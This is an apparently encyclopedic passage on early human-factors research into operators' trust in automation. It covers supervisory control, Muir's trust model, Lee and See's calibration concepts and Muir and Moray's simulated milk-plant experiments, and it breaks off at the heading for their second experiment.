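# Early models of human trust in automation: supervisory control, process control and trust as a matter of degree

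## Supervising an automatic plant

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will do its job properly, in a situation where it might not. Researchers study it in human factors, the field concerned with how well people and equipment suit each other. "Automation" here means equipment that senses, decides or acts in place of a person, and the person who looks after it is the operator. In the 1980s engineers and psychologists wanted to know why operators of automatic plants sometimes leave the automation on and sometimes switch it off and do the work by hand. The psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed an account of what trust in a machine consists of, and she and Neville Moray tested it on people running a simulated milk plant. Engineers had already studied the operator's job, which was then a new kind of work.

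A worker can keep a tank of water at 70 degrees by reading a thermometer and adjusting the valve on a steam pipe that heats the tank. The worker opens the valve a little if the water is too cool and closes it a little if the water is too hot. Each reading leads to an action that changes the next reading, a cycle engineers call a control loop. A temperature sensor, a motor on the valve and a small computer can run this loop without help. In supervisory control, the worker chooses the target temperature (the set point), watches the reading while the equipment runs the loop, and can put the valve back under hand control. Process control is the job of keeping a continuous flow, such as milk, oil or steam, at the required rate, level or temperature, whether a person or a computer does it.

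In February 1983 the US National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors convened nine experts in Sarasota, Florida, for two days to discuss how to study this work. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the meeting, and Moray was one of the nine. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), traces the term to the supervisor of a human staff, who gives general directions, leaves the details to others and gets summaries back. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop, acting on new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the computer only condenses data for display or turns a broad command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, so may not know which of the two is happening.

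A simple example of supervisory control is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The "computer" here is a few relays. In a large plant, one person and one computer may supervise many low-level controllers, and the person cannot be aware of everything that happens.

Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps:

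1. Plan: decide what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down.
2. Instruct: program the computer accordingly.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments to the set points.
4. Intervene: break into the loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: draw from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

The steps feed back on each other at different speeds. Within the monitoring step, the operator can adjust the tank's set point and watch the result with little or no delay. Taking over when the valve sticks, then giving the computer new instructions, takes longer. Learning that the valve tends to stick in cold weather, and planning around it, is slower still. Plants also differ in how much of the work the operator does. In a nuclear power station, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme emergency, while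 the operators take the follow-up actions and handle milder failures entirely themselves.

### From steering to watching

Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described supervising an automatic plant that is running normally as a search task. Each variable has a set point and a tolerance band around it, and the operator scans the instruments to check that every value is within its band. With conventional instruments, this requires hardly any action. When a value goes out of its band and stays out, the operator has to resume active control, using valves, switches or typed commands. People can read only one instrument accurately at a time, and a large power station may have thousands of displays and controls, so the operator can be looking at one dial when another starts to show a problem.

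Moray also mentioned operators who claimed to prefer older, less automatic systems with poorer displays. They felt that they were controlling the process itself on the old equipment, but the positions of indicators on the new equipment.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that operators' manual skills decay without use, especially their judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A former expert who has spent months watching an automatic controller may now perform like a beginner. On taking over, such an operator can set the process swinging and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the plant or from their own poor control. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill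 than usual.

Operators of an automatic plant may also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry has no such preparation. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

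The most reliable plant therefore gives its operators the least practice, and Bainbridge argued that it may need the greatest investment in their training. One of her remedies was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impossible. She rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

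### Too little use and too much

Choosing either automatic or manual control can be a mistake. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call it disuse when people reject what a machine can do, and misuse when they rely on it inappropriately. They illustrate disuse with paper mills and misuse with a cruise ship.

The mill example comes from Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a study of workplaces that had brought in computers. The mill operators had learned the process by being near the equipment and handling it, and had rarely put that knowledge into words. Now they worked from screens in a control room, where they could not feel the effect of a command. Zuboff described their doubt as continual questioning: "Have I done anything? How can I be sure?" Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a review of the book, reports that operators were unsure what the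 symbols on the screens meant and used closed-circuit television to look at the floors they used to walk. Lee and See write that some operators rejected the automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit to the mills.

Other operators at the mills went to the opposite extreme, according to another review, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. They relied on the computer so fully that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it appeared on the screen. At the most advanced mill, operators lost concentration so badly that they were ordered to write logs that the computer made unnecessary. Bainbridge had already dismissed that remedy, arguing that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

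Zuboff's interviews and observations are better at showing how distrust felt than at measuring how often it led people to switch to manual. People may also avoid a machine for reasons other than distrust. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. She used the example to argue that when a skilled job is reduced to monitoring, it is boring, carries heavy responsibility and lowers the worker's status. Those operators may have trusted the controller but wanted to do the work themselves.

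The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with its autopilot taking position data from a satellite (GPS) receiver. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) recount in their analysis of the accident that the receiver lost the satellite signals shortly after departure; investigators later found that the antenna had come away from its cable. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from a known starting point and its speed and heading. The NTSB (the US National Transportation Safety Board) explained that this method ignores wind, current and sea. The autopilot therefore followed an estimate that drifted away from the ship's true position.

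This account of events on the bridge comes from testimony in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The officers of successive watches plotted the hourly position from the GPS receiver. The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent system that uses radio stations on land, but the officers treated it as a backup, and the second officer said he did not use it to verify the GPS. Early in the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target at about the time and place where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare on the water kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he told the master that the ship had passed it. Around 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more. When the master came to the bridge, the displays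 showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track.

At about 22:25, some 34 hours after sailing, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause. It also listed the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Ignorance clearly played a part, since the NTSB found that the officers knew the basic operation of the equipment but lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. "Overreliance" describes what the officers did, and it is reasonable to infer from it that they trusted the equipment too much. In *On Your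 Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) cite research relevant to the case which found that operators perceive reliable systems as trustworthy, and the navigator had judged all the equipment to be in perfect order before the ship sailed.

### Trust in the 1984 report

Lee and See note that Sheridan argued as early as 1975 that trust might mediate the relationship between people and machines as it does between people. Sheridan and Hennessy discuss the idea in about two pages of their 1984 report. They write that an operator at a console knows the state of the plant mostly through displays, and that what he or she can learn from them, especially in an emergency, affects whether he or she trusts a low-level controller to carry out a command. An operator who doesn't trust a trustworthy controller spends much additional time checking low-level functions, and beyond some point prefers to do the task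 by hand and is more efficient that way. Sheridan and Hennessy write that "it is the perception of trustworthiness that determines operator behavior", not actual trustworthiness.

In an experiment reported by Ephrath in 1980 and cited by Bainbridge, operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. It is probably too strong to say that trust determines reliance. Lee and See hold that trust only guides it, since an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Bainbridge also quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She took this as a sign of how much the operator's perception of the computer's abilities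 matters, although the difference between the two cases was the workload.

Sheridan and Hennessy described two dimensions of trust: how predictable the consequences of different actions are, and how desirable. If the controller on the water tank always overshoots by two degrees, for example, the result is undesirable but predictable, so the operator can allow for it. They remarked that when trouble is unavoidable, one would at least like to be able to predict it. They also distinguished trust in how a system performs from trust in what it reports about its own performance. An operator wonders whether an emergency subsystem will work when needed, and also whether to believe the warning lights. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a receiver that was no longer fixing the ship's position and a display that suggested it was, and they checked one against the other.

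Trust affects most of the five steps of the cycle. When planning, operators can divide the work correctly between themselves and the machine only if they accurately judge how trustworthy it is. When monitoring, they check the machine more if they distrust it. Trust also determines, at least in part, when they intervene, and Sheridan and Hennessy considered it a failure to intervene too often out of mistrust or too seldom out of excessive trust. Learning should then bring operators' trust closer to the machine's actual trustworthiness, provided that the system gives reasonable feedback.

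If that does not happen, they recommended making the system's performance more transparent, so that users can see how it works through the displays. They warned that greater transparency need not increase trust. That makes sense if the aim is accuracy, because a clear view of a poor controller should lower trust in it. They preferred to give operators a choice of displays rather than every detail at once, with some displays in direct contact with the task and others summarizing it through an intermediary that the operator could rely on.

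They expected novices to distrust a new system and thought this usually appropriate, partly because novices are themselves unreliable. But the only study they cited on trust conflicted with this expectation. Wood showed in 1982 that relatively inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer algorithm even when readily available evidence shows that they can do it better and faster themselves.

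These were the views of nine specialists after two days of discussion, and Sheridan and Hennessy did not present them as a theory. They thought that trust might have many components, including statistical confidence in what a part of the system will do and the consequences expected from it. They suggested that measuring an operator's trust would help predict the operator's performance, and that a consistent bias in that trust might call for better diagnostics or training. One possible sign was whether the operator treats a given situation as an emergency. They reported no measurements, and asked for research into the criteria by which people ought to trust a machine, so that a theory could be built.

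## Muir's account of what trust in a machine consists of

Sheridan and Hennessy had asked for a theory of trust in machines, and Muir developed one as a doctoral student in Moray's group in Toronto. She published a first version in *Trust between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids* (1987) and the full model in the first part of the two-part *Trust in Automation* (1994). Her model combined two accounts of trust between people in a grid. The rows were the expectations that the sociologist Bernard Barber said people have of those they trust. The columns were the stages that the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna used to describe how trust between two partners changes as they get to know each other.

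### Barber's three expectations

In *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), Barber treated trust as expectation and identified at least three kinds in social life. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the physical, biological and moral orders will continue. People expect dropped objects to fall, human life to go on and other people to behave decently on the whole.

Technical competence is the narrower expectation that someone will perform a particular role well, as a patient expects a surgeon to operate skilfully. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, writes that such competence may include expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance.

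By fiduciary responsibility, Barber meant the expectation that people will put another person's interests before their own when their position demands it. The term comes from law, where a fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a duty to do this. A patient, for example, expects a surgeon not to recommend a needless operation for the fee. This expectation is independent of the expectation that the surgeon is skilled, since a highly skilled surgeon may still be greedy.

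Muir applied all three to machines. For competence, she also drew on the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who in 1983 divided human behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action, such as steering a car. Rule-based behaviour applies a known procedure to a familiar situation, and knowledge-based behaviour works out a response to an unfamiliar one. A machine can be competent at one of these but not at another. A pump controller may hold a steady flow and shut the pump off when a tank runs dry, yet have no response to a leak its designers never considered.

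### Predictability, dependability and faith

In *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), Rempel, Holmes and Zanna studied couples. In their account, trust grows out of shared experience, which leads each partner to attribute lasting traits to the other. Trust also requires being willing to take risks and feeling secure that the other person cares.

Predictability comes first. One partner notices that the other behaves consistently, for example by always phoning when running late, and begins to anticipate what the other will do. Dependability follows when attention shifts from particular acts to the person. This step needs some risk, because partners learn whether someone is dependable only in situations where that person could have let them down. Faith comes last and concerns situations the couple have never faced, such as a serious illness, where past behaviour cannot settle how a partner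 will respond. Rempel and colleagues described faith as an emotional security that lets people "go beyond the available evidence".

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, calls this model hierarchical. Trust rests on specific behaviour at the first stage, on qualities one person attributes to the other at the second, and on convictions about the future at the third.

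### The grid

Muir's grid shows what a person would believe at each stage of experience for each expectation. Muir uses *j* for whoever or whatever the person trusts. The table below paraphrases the version that Lee reproduces in the 2020 thesis, with a machine in place of *j*.

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: physical | Events follow natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will stay the same |
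| Persistence: biological | Human life has survived so far | Its survival follows laws | It will go on surviving |
| Persistence: moral | People and computers act decently | They are decent by nature | They will go on being decent |
| Technical competence | The machine behaves predictably | It is dependable by nature | It will stay dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine acts responsibly every time | It is responsible by nature | It will stay responsible |

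Muir gave each column a meaning that fits machines. Predictability is how consistent the machine's actions seem to the operator in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the capability of the machine as a whole, not just on specific parts of it. Faith is the expectation that the machine will also perform in future situations, which goes beyond the evidence of its behaviour so far. From left to right, the operator extrapolates further from what he or she has seen.

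The persistence rows probably explain little about why one operator trusts a pump and another doesn't, because everyone in a dairy expects milk to continue to follow the laws of physics. The differences between operators, and between good and bad machines, should appear in the competence and responsibility rows.

For example, an automatic pump might move milk from a storage vat to a heater. The operator types in a flow rate and the controller adjusts the motor until the pump delivers it. In the competence row, predictability means that the pump has responded in the same way each of the many times the operator has asked for 50 litres a minute. Dependability comes with more experience, when the operator stops thinking about single deliveries and regards it as a good pump that can be counted on for the whole shift. Faith is the expectation that the pump will also cope with conditions the operator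 has never seen it handle, such as a nearly empty vat or a sudden change in the requested rate.

For a pump, responsibility means doing its duty in the plant, such as keeping the heater supplied without letting the vat overflow. The operator finds the pump doing this at every check (predictability), then concludes that the pump is built for and suited to it (dependability), and finally expects the pump to go on doing it when conditions change and nobody is watching (faith). A pump can be competent without being responsible. If it delivers exactly the 50 litres a minute that the operator requested while the vat overflows, it is competent at producing that flow but is failing in its duty to the plant.

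The pump also shows a weakness in the grid. If it delivers 45 litres every time the operator asks for 50, it is perfectly predictable, so it satisfies the first cell of the competence row. But most people would hesitate to call it competent. Sheridan and Hennessy had distinguished the predictability of a result from its desirability, but this cell covers only predictability.

### What Muir predicted

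Muir expected competence to describe trust in a machine better than responsibility does. To test this, Muir and Moray asked operators to rate a machine's competence, its responsibility and their overall trust in it. They then used linear regression, which fits a straight line to the relation between two sets of ratings, to see which of the first two ratings followed overall trust more closely. They report in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

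She also predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the order that Rempel and colleagues had proposed for couples. A new operator would judge the machine by how consistently it acted, a more experienced one by its dependability, and a veteran by faith. Zuboff's observations partly support this. According to Lee and See, trust in the workplaces she studied depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. However, Muir and Moray's experiments contradicted the predicted order.

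Muir's most important prediction for a plant was that operators would leave a trusted pump in automatic mode, and would check a distrusted one more often or take it over by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy expected the same. If so, ratings of trust would help a designer forecast which functions people will hand to the machine. Victor Riley, who studied operators' use of automation in the 1990s, argued that other influences, such as risk and mental workload, may affect the choice between automatic and manual control more than trust does. A correlation between trust and use would therefore not show that trust is the main cause.

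### Calibration and how to correct it

Muir wanted operators' trust to be well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, rather than as high as possible. Lee and See show calibration on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

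In 1987 Muir gave four pieces of advice for bringing trust closer to the diagonal:

- Help users to perceive how trustworthy the machine is, by training them in how it works and by making its decisions easier to interpret.
- Change the standard by which they judge it. Users should know the limits of the machine's performance and how reliable it is within them, so that they don't expect perfection.
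- Improve their ability to divide the work, and give them clear authority over the machine in decisions about the task.
- Find out where the poor calibration comes from and treat that cause selectively.

The last piece of advice means that different operators may need different remedies. An operator who distrusts the milk pump because its display is hard to read needs a better display. One who distrusts it because they believe all pumps fail when the milk is cold needs to see it working with cold milk. One who trusts the pump too much needs to learn its limits.

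By 1994 Muir had also advised managers to introduce a new machine carefully and limit its errors early on, when a failure could make users distrust it. She considered distrust especially hard to overcome after a machine that people had trusted failed. One reason may be that an operator who has switched the pump to manual no longer sees how well it performs in automatic mode, and so gets no evidence that could restore trust. But a careful introduction may lead operators to overrate the machine if they see it only under easy conditions at first, which is the error that the advice about limits was meant to prevent.

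Calibration as Muir described it compares one level of trust with one level of capability. Lee and See use two further terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one pump is far better than another and the operator trusts it only slightly more, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. An operator with high functional specificity may trust the pump's motor but not its flow display. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the pump less when the vat is nearly empty and more after a refill, while one with low temporal specificity responds only to changes that last.

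It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone trusts a machine too much. Researchers have often judged operators complacent by counting the faults they missed. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Moray re-examined a well-known experiment of this kind in 1999 and concluded that its operators had most probably divided their attention optimally. They missed faults because nobody can look at everything, and it makes sense to look less often at equipment that rarely fails. Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Raja Parasuraman later proposed comparing how often operators check a reading with how often they should. They proposed calling operators complacent if they check too little and sceptical if they check too much.

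People who are inclined to trust automation are not necessarily worse at supervising it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who gave people a questionnaire on complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and the others 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. The experiment counted detected failures, so Moray's objection to that measure also applies to it.

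### Can a pump have motives or duties?

Two parts of Muir's grid sound odd when applied to a pump. The last column is headed "faith in motives", and the last row concerns whether the machine is responsible. For Barber, a responsible person gives up some private advantage for someone else's benefit. A pump has no motives and no private advantage to give up.

Muir redefined faith and responsibility to fit machines. Faith became an expectation about how the machine would perform in future situations, with no reference to motives. Responsibility became carrying out a duty that people had assigned to the machine. She also expected responsibility to matter less than competence, in effect conceding that it transfers less well to machines. According to Lee's thesis, Muir described responsibility as the expectation that human motives are reliable, which points to the people behind the machine.

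The new meanings remove the absurdity, but they also make the parts of the grid more alike. For a pump, performing a function well and doing an assigned duty are often the same thing. Dependability and faith are also similar, since faith in the competence row is just the expectation that the machine will stay dependable. An operator who gives a pump similar ratings for all of these may be doing so because they differ little, rather than out of carelessness.

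Some evidence suggests that people bring social habits to machines. Lee and See cite experiments by Nass and Lee (2001) in which software that told users they should definitely do something appealed to dominant people, while software that suggested perhaps doing it appealed to submissive ones. In a study by Furlough and colleagues (2019), people read about tasks on which a human and a robot had failed together. They gave the robot a larger share of the blame when it was described as autonomous, so they were evidently willing to hold a machine responsible in some sense. But these findings concern software that addresses its users in sentences and robots that act as partners. A pump does neither, and people's social response to it may be much weaker.

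Trust in machines may also develop differently from trust in people. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) argued that people expect a machine to perform more consistently than a human adviser, and expect the human to adapt better when the situation changes. If so, the same mistake should reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that observers who saw a forecasting algorithm make an error lost confidence in it more readily than in a human forecaster who made the same error. Rempel's couples start with low expectations and build trust from there, whereas an operator may start by expecting a machine to be nearly perfect.

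A more practical objection comes from air traffic control. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* cites some evidence that controllers do not think in terms of trusting their equipment. They ask whether it is reliable, and regard a system as something that either works or doesn't. The paper's example is Short-term Conflict Alert, an alarm that warns controllers when aircraft are on course to come too close together. British controllers have used it since March 1996, after long trials, and have answered detailed questionnaires about it, but the word "trust" does not appear in any of the reports on the alarm. The reports cover nuisance alerts, how well the alarm works as a safety net, training and displays. Similarly, the first study in *Trust in human supervisory control domains*, a University of Southampton thesis, found that control engineers think of trust in terms of the setting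 they work in and put more emphasis on making it observable.

Air traffic controllers tend not to use the word "trust", but they may still have the attitude. When a Dutch aerospace laboratory asked them, over 60 per cent disagreed with a statement that they did not trust new air traffic technology. They have also come to rely on the conflict alarm despite its known reliability problems. The Eurocontrol review concludes that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits. This is very close to what Muir meant by calibration, and it does not require attributing motives to the alarm.

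Sheridan's 1988 list of seven attributes of a trusted system relies much less on human relationships, though it still includes a word for a mental state, "intention". The attributes are reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, usefulness, dependence and "explication of intention", meaning that the system makes clear what it is going to do.

### Performance, process and purpose

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray recast the parts of trust in automation as three bases: performance, process and purpose. (This is the Lee of Lee and See, not the author of the 2020 thesis.) Their paper came out before Muir's full model, but she had done her research first, and they used her questionnaire. Lee and See rebuilt the scheme in 2004 from a wide survey of research on trust, including studies of managers,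 companies and marriage.

| Basis | What the operator knows | Example: the milk pump | Barber | Rempel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, now and in the past | It has delivered the requested flow all week | Competence | Predictability |
| Process | How it works, and whether that suits the situation | It measures the flow and corrects the motor speed | Persistence | Dependability |
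| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | They built it to feed a heater with milk | Fiduciary responsibility | Faith |

Purpose answers the question about motives more clearly than Muir's grid does, because the designers had intentions that an operator can find out. Lee and See note that this kind of trust often depends on whether anyone has told the operator what those intentions were. An operator who knows that a pump was built for milk and may be a poor choice for thick cream has a good reason to trust it only with the milk.

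The Royal Majesty's officers had evidence of the GPS receiver's good performance but knew too little about its process, or how it worked. That knowledge would have given them a reason to check it.

Lee and See also describe how people reason from one basis to another. An operator who watches the pump recover from a disturbance may infer how its controller works, and from that infer what its designers intended. An operator can also start from the designers' purpose and guess how the pump will perform. Trust suffers when such an inference conflicts with what the operator sees. Trust that rests on several bases tends to be more stable than trust that rests on one. Much of the evidence for these claims comes from relations between people, including a finding that managers quickly lose people's trust when their actions don't match their declared intentions.

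Lee and See's scheme is simpler than Muir's grid. Muir treated Barber's expectations and the stages of Rempel and colleagues as separate dimensions, so an operator could be at any stage with respect to any expectation. Lee and See treat the two dimensions as largely the same and place both sets on a single list, where competence and predictability are both forms of performance. They also don't require a fixed order, since an operator who can reason in either direction may begin with purpose and learn about performance later.

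Some of the matches are rough. Barber's persistence is about natural laws and common decency, and it is hard to see why it belongs with the workings of a particular controller. Predictability is also hard to place. Lee and See include it in their definition of performance, but in their table of earlier studies they list Jennings's predictability under process. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) likewise describes two three-stage definitions of trust as somewhat overlapping. The first stage in its account is building an accurate mental model of the system, so that the operator can both understand and predict it, which puts knowledge of process at the start, alongside predictability.

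Lee and See's definition of trust has held up better than any list of its parts, and the 2020 thesis reports that nearly all later studies of trust in automation follow it. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An agent is a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Trust would not be needed if the outcome were certain or if nothing could go wrong for the operator.

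Lee and See chose the word "attitude" because earlier writers had used "trust" for several different things. Barber and Rempel's group meant an expectation. The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman meant a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and others meant the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguished these using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator who believes that the pump has delivered the right flow all week comes to trust it, intends to leave it in automatic mode, and does so unless something prevents it. The statements in Muir's cells, such as the one that a machine behaves predictably, look more like beliefs than like trust itself. An operator could firmly believe that the pump is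 predictable and still not trust it, for instance because it predictably delivers too little milk.

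## The milk-plant experiments of Muir and Moray

Muir's predictions were about operators who know a machine well and can choose whether to use it. To test these predictions, she and Moray needed a plant with an automatic component that they could make better or worse. They ran two experiments with engineering students on Pasteurizer, a computer simulation of a dairy, and reported both in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the simulation to repeat the first experiment. Lee's 2020 thesis describes how to run the plant and gives several of the original averages second-hand.

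### How the plant works

Pasteurizing means heating milk enough to kill harmful bacteria without burning it. In the simulation, raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump moves it from there to a heater, where steam warms it, and a three-way valve then sends it to one of three places:

- Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat as finished product.
- Milk below 70 degrees returns to the main vat and has to pass through the heater again.
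- Milk above 85 degrees has burnt and goes to the waste vat.

The operator tries to finish as much milk as possible. In Lee's version, the screen shows a running score, the amount of finished milk divided by the amount that has left the main vat. If the pump has moved 1,600 litres and 1,520 of them have reached the output vat, the score is 95 per cent. Milk that returns for reheating lowers the score even though it isn't lost, because the pump has to move it twice. The operator also has to keep the main vat at about 500 litres, and can't protect the score by pumping very slowly, because the vat would fill up. If the vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

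The operator always runs the heater by hand, choosing the flow and temperature of the steam. Lee calculated the milk's temperature with the method for a parallel-flow heat exchanger, in which a hot and a cold stream run side by side in the same direction without mixing. In the standard formula, the heat that passes between them each second is

*Q* = *U* × *A* × Δ*T*

where *U* measures how easily heat crosses the wall between the streams, *A* is the area of the wall, and Δ*T* is an average of the temperature difference between steam and milk along the way.

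As a result, the operator can't set the pump and the heater separately. Suppose milk enters the heater at 10 degrees, flows at 20 litres a second and leaves at 75 degrees. If the pump speeds up to 22 litres a second and the steam gives up the same heat as before, the milk warms by 59 degrees instead of 65. It leaves at 69 degrees, and the valve sends it back. The real drop in temperature would be a little smaller, since faster milk draws slightly more heat from the steam. The operator therefore has to add steam when the pump speeds up and reduce it when the pump slows down, so that the milk doesn't burn.

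The pump has two modes. In manual mode, the operator types in a target flow. In automatic mode, a controller sets the target to match the rate at which raw milk enters the plant, which keeps the vat level steady as long as the pump delivers that flow. The screen shows which mode is on, and the operator can switch between them. Muir and Moray used the share of time in automatic mode to measure how much operators relied on the automation.

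### Training and questions

Six male engineering students took part in the first experiment. Lee describes them as graduate students with experience in process control or thermodynamics. They trained for at least seven sessions and until their mean score reached 80 per cent. In Lee's training, which followed the original, trainees studied the plant with a manual and practised controlling the pump by hand. They then learned to switch modes, practised automatic control, and finally ran the plant in whichever mode they liked. Training to a fixed standard makes it less likely that a low rating of the pump reflects confusion about the plant. The original operators could earn a bonus, but Lee's could not.

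The operators rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line. A mark at the left end meant "none at all" or "not at all", and one at the right end meant "extremely high". A mark 83 millimetres from the left end scored 83. Their overall trust was their answer to a single question about how much they trusted the pump. They also rated how much they trusted the pump to respond accurately and how much they trusted its display.

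The other questions covered the expectations in Muir's grid. Operators judged whether the pump produced the flows they requested (competence) and whether it did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system (responsibility). They also rated how well they could predict the pump from moment to moment, how far they could count on it, whether it responded the same way at different times, and whether it would cope with future conditions. Muir and Moray used these answers to find out which expectation best predicted overall trust.

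### Nine versions of the pump

Each operator ran nine versions of the plant, four times each. The versions differed only in the pump, whose control and display could each be exact, have a constant error or have a variable error. Muir and Moray combined every kind of control with every kind of display.

In Lee's version, a constant control error made the pump deliver 10 per cent more than the target. For a variable control error, the computer drew the flow at random from a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, so about two thirds of the draws fell within 2 per cent of the target. With a constant display error, the display showed 10 per cent more than the true flow, and with a variable one it showed the true flow plus a random amount. The table shows the effect of these settings when the operator or the controller requests 20 litres a second.

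| Control | Honest display | Constant display error | Variable display error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Delivers 20, shows 20 | Delivers 20, shows 22 | Delivers 20, shows a figure that varies around 20 |
| Constant error | Delivers 22, shows 22 | Delivers 22, shows 24.2 | Delivers 22, shows a figure that varies around 22 |
| Variable error | Delivers about 20, shows the true flow | Delivers about 20, shows 10 per cent more than the true flow | Delivers about 20, shows a figure that varies around the true flow |

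Lee told the operators that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants, but not which plants had a problem or what it was. They had to work this out from the screen, which was sometimes difficult. For example, a pump set to 20 litres a second could show 22 because of a constant error in either the display or the control. The operator could tell which only by watching the main vat, which held steady if the display was wrong and lost two litres a second if the control was wrong.

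### Constant and variable errors

Lee reports that operators in the original experiment trusted pumps with exact control most, pumps with a constant control error less, and pumps with a variable control error least. Trust was also highest when the display was accurate, lower when it had a constant error, and lowest when it had a variable error.

This order does not match the damage the errors could do. A run in Lee's version has 80 steps. If each step is one second, a pump that delivers 22 litres a second instead of 20 takes an extra 160 litres out of the vat during a run, almost a third of its contents. A typical variable error is only 0.4 litres a second, which would change the vat level by just 32 litres even if it went in the same direction for the whole run. Lee may not have matched the original settings exactly, but Muir and Moray also found that a small, unpredictable error lowered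 trust more than a large, constant one.

A likely reason is that operators can correct for a constant error. Once they know the pump always delivers a tenth too much, they can ask for correspondingly less, which they can't do when the error changes at random. The ratings fit Sheridan and Hennessy's remark about wanting to predict unavoidable trouble. But operators also wanted accuracy, since they trusted the pump with the constant error less than the accurate pump, although both were predictable.

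Constant errors may also be harder to notice. An operator who adjusts the target until the vat level stops moving may never notice that the pump is 10 per cent off, whereas a reading that keeps changing is hard to miss. If so, the variable errors lowered trust more partly because more operators saw them.

Trust rose from the first run on a plant to the fourth. According to Lee, it tended to grow when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error was variable. This pattern would appear if operators were learning to correct for a constant error. However, they were also getting more practice running each plant, which could have made them feel better about everything in it. The rise was probably small, since Muir and Moray concluded that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions.

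With only six operators, one unusual person makes up a sixth of every average. The design reduces this problem because every operator rated all nine plants. Muir and Moray could compare each operator's trust in a bad pump with the same person's trust in a good one, so someone who gave everything high marks would not distort the result. But the comparison can't show whether people other than male engineering students would react the same way. In Lee's first repetition, only the display errors had a significant effect on overall trust.

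### The second experiment

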